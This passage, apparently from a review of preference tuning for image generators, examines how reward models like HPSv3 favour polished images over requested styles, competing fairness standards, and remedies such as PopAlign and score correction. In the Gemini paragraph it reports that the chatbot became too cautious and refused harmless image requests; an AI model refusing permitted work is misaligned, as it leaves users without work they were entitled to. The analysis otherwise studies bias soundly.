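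A second test used 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, mostly from skilled photographers. For each one, a generator made a clean picture from a caption that left out the style. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, even when the scoring prompt specified the style. With that gap, the basic Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 99.7% of people would choose the clean picture, although accounting for the uncertainty in HPSv3's scores would lower the figure. The two pictures also differ in ways other than style, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

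Generators trained on these scores behave similarly. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1 [dev] trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the rough prompt matched that prompt no better than the picture it made from the ordinary caption. It also drew happy faces on request but often failed to draw angry or frightened ones. FLUX.1 Krea, whose developers wanted to avoid the usual AI look, did best among the FLUX models.

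The best reply to this criticism is that most users want polish. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" rarely wants grain and motion blur, and a service needs a default. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, but they offer no data on how many users want something else. The reply is a good defense for prompts that leave the style open, although the default can still be too glossy. In Shen and colleagues' tests, people gave FLUX lower overall ratings after training had raised its HPSv2.1 score.

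Favouring polish is not justified when the user asks for blur, because the user has stated a preference in the prompt. A service can follow such requests and still produce polished images for ordinary prompts. Google's image model Nano Banana had an average HPSv3 score of 12.1 on the ordinary captions, about the same as FLUX.1 [dev] at 12.2. On the rough prompts, where the score should fall, Nano Banana's fell to 2.7 and FLUX.1 [dev]'s fell only to 9.1.

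### What a fair depiction could mean

The prompt often makes clear what style the user wants, but developers need a standard for how to represent groups of people when the prompt leaves that open, and the obvious standards conflict.

One option is to match real shares, so that if 90% of the nurses in a country are women, 90% of the pictures of nurses show women. But the prompt "a nurse" doesn't specify a country or year, and some people object to repeating an imbalance they consider unjust. A reward model that follows employment statistics also doesn't produce real shares. If the reference model already draws women 90% of the time and the reward model scores pictures of women 0.5 points higher, a model that exactly solves the common objective with β = 0.25 draws women 98.5% of the time.

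Equal shares require no statistics, but they depend on which groups are listed. Seven ethnic groups would get about 14% each, and splitting one of them would change every group's share. Cai and colleagues use equal shares only as a baseline for measuring bias and don't claim that every activity should be depicted that way.

A third standard is to follow the prompt. It requires a woman for "a female engineer" but permits any engineer for "an engineer", so a generator could meet it while drawing only men when the prompt doesn't specify gender. SDXL came close to doing so in a test reported in *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024), with no women in 100 pictures of engineers and six in 100 pictures of doctors.

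For some prompts, showing each group equally often would be historically inaccurate. Every US president in the 1800s was a white man, so a set of pictures of them that varied in race or gender would be false.

In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini chatbot after users asked for German soldiers of 1943 and received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google restored the feature about six months later with a newer model, at first for paying users.

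A fixed order of priorities would resolve many such cases. The generator would follow the user's explicit words first, then known facts about the time and place, and apply a chosen mix of people only where neither settles who should appear. Someone still has to choose that mix, and the system has to recognize which prompts are historical, even though a prompt like "a medieval king" may be meant for a school textbook or a fantasy novel.

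### Testing the remedies

A single picture of a male doctor is not biased, so a score for single pictures cannot express a goal about the mix of people across pictures. PopAlign compares sets of pictures. The losing set comes from a neutral prompt such as "engineer", and the winning set comes from prompts that specify identities, such as "Asian male engineer". Training labels both sets with the neutral prompt. To make training practical, Li and colleagues break the comparison down into single pictures and denoising steps. The loss is then nearly the same as Diffusion-KTO's, with the winning and losing sets replacing liked and disliked images, so only the choice of sets reflects the goal about the mix. If men make up 94% of the losing set and 50% of the winning one, training discourages pictures of men more often than it encourages them, and does the opposite for pictures of women.

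PopAlign reduced SDXL's gender discrepancy, which measures distance from equal shares, from 0.417 to 0.184. With two genders, that means moving from about a 79/21 split to about 63/37. The discrepancy for race fell from 0.666 to 0.258. Automatic quality scores stayed about the same, and the model still followed 98.0% of prompts that named an identity, compared with 99.8% before. But the researchers avoided historical prompts, so the results don't show whether the method would repeat Gemini's mistake.

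Balanced preference data doesn't correct a biased generator, because when the reward scores men and women equally, the exact solution keeps the reference model's shares. Cai and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on 2.94 million pairs in which the woman always won. Using it on their video generator lowered the share of men from 90% to 65%. In theory, getting from 90% to 50% requires a reward bonus for women of β · ln 9, or about 2.2β. The same bonus would turn an even split into 90% women, so the right bonus depends on the prompt.

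Asking raters about quality instead of preference costs almost nothing, but it reduces the attractiveness bias only a little and can't repair existing datasets. Correcting the scores can. Mannering and colleagues replace a score S with

Ŝ = S + a·A + b

where A is the predicted attractiveness of the face. They choose a and b to make Ŝ carry as little information about A as possible while staying close to S. Over four reward models and five generators, correlations between attractiveness and score of 0.07 to 0.35 fell to 0.11 or less. The attractiveness predictor is only 81% accurate on yes-or-no labels, though, and inherits its own annotators' taste. The test also covered only the scores of finished pictures. A generator trained on Ŝ could still learn to increase whatever aspects of attractiveness the predictor misses.

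Taylor and colleagues recommend replacing the general aesthetic score with measures of specific properties, such as photorealism. Developers would then have to state which properties they want, and users could choose a generator that suits their taste.

Personal reward models learn from each user's own choices, so in principle each person gets their own style instead of the majority's. Most people will supply only a few dozen choices, so such a model would have to rely heavily on the choices of other users who seem similar, which risks the stereotyping found in Lei and colleagues' safety profiles. It would learn a user's biases along with their taste in color. Someone who usually picks young, light-skinned faces would get more of them when asking for a doctor, and might use the picture in a hospital brochure that thousands of people see.
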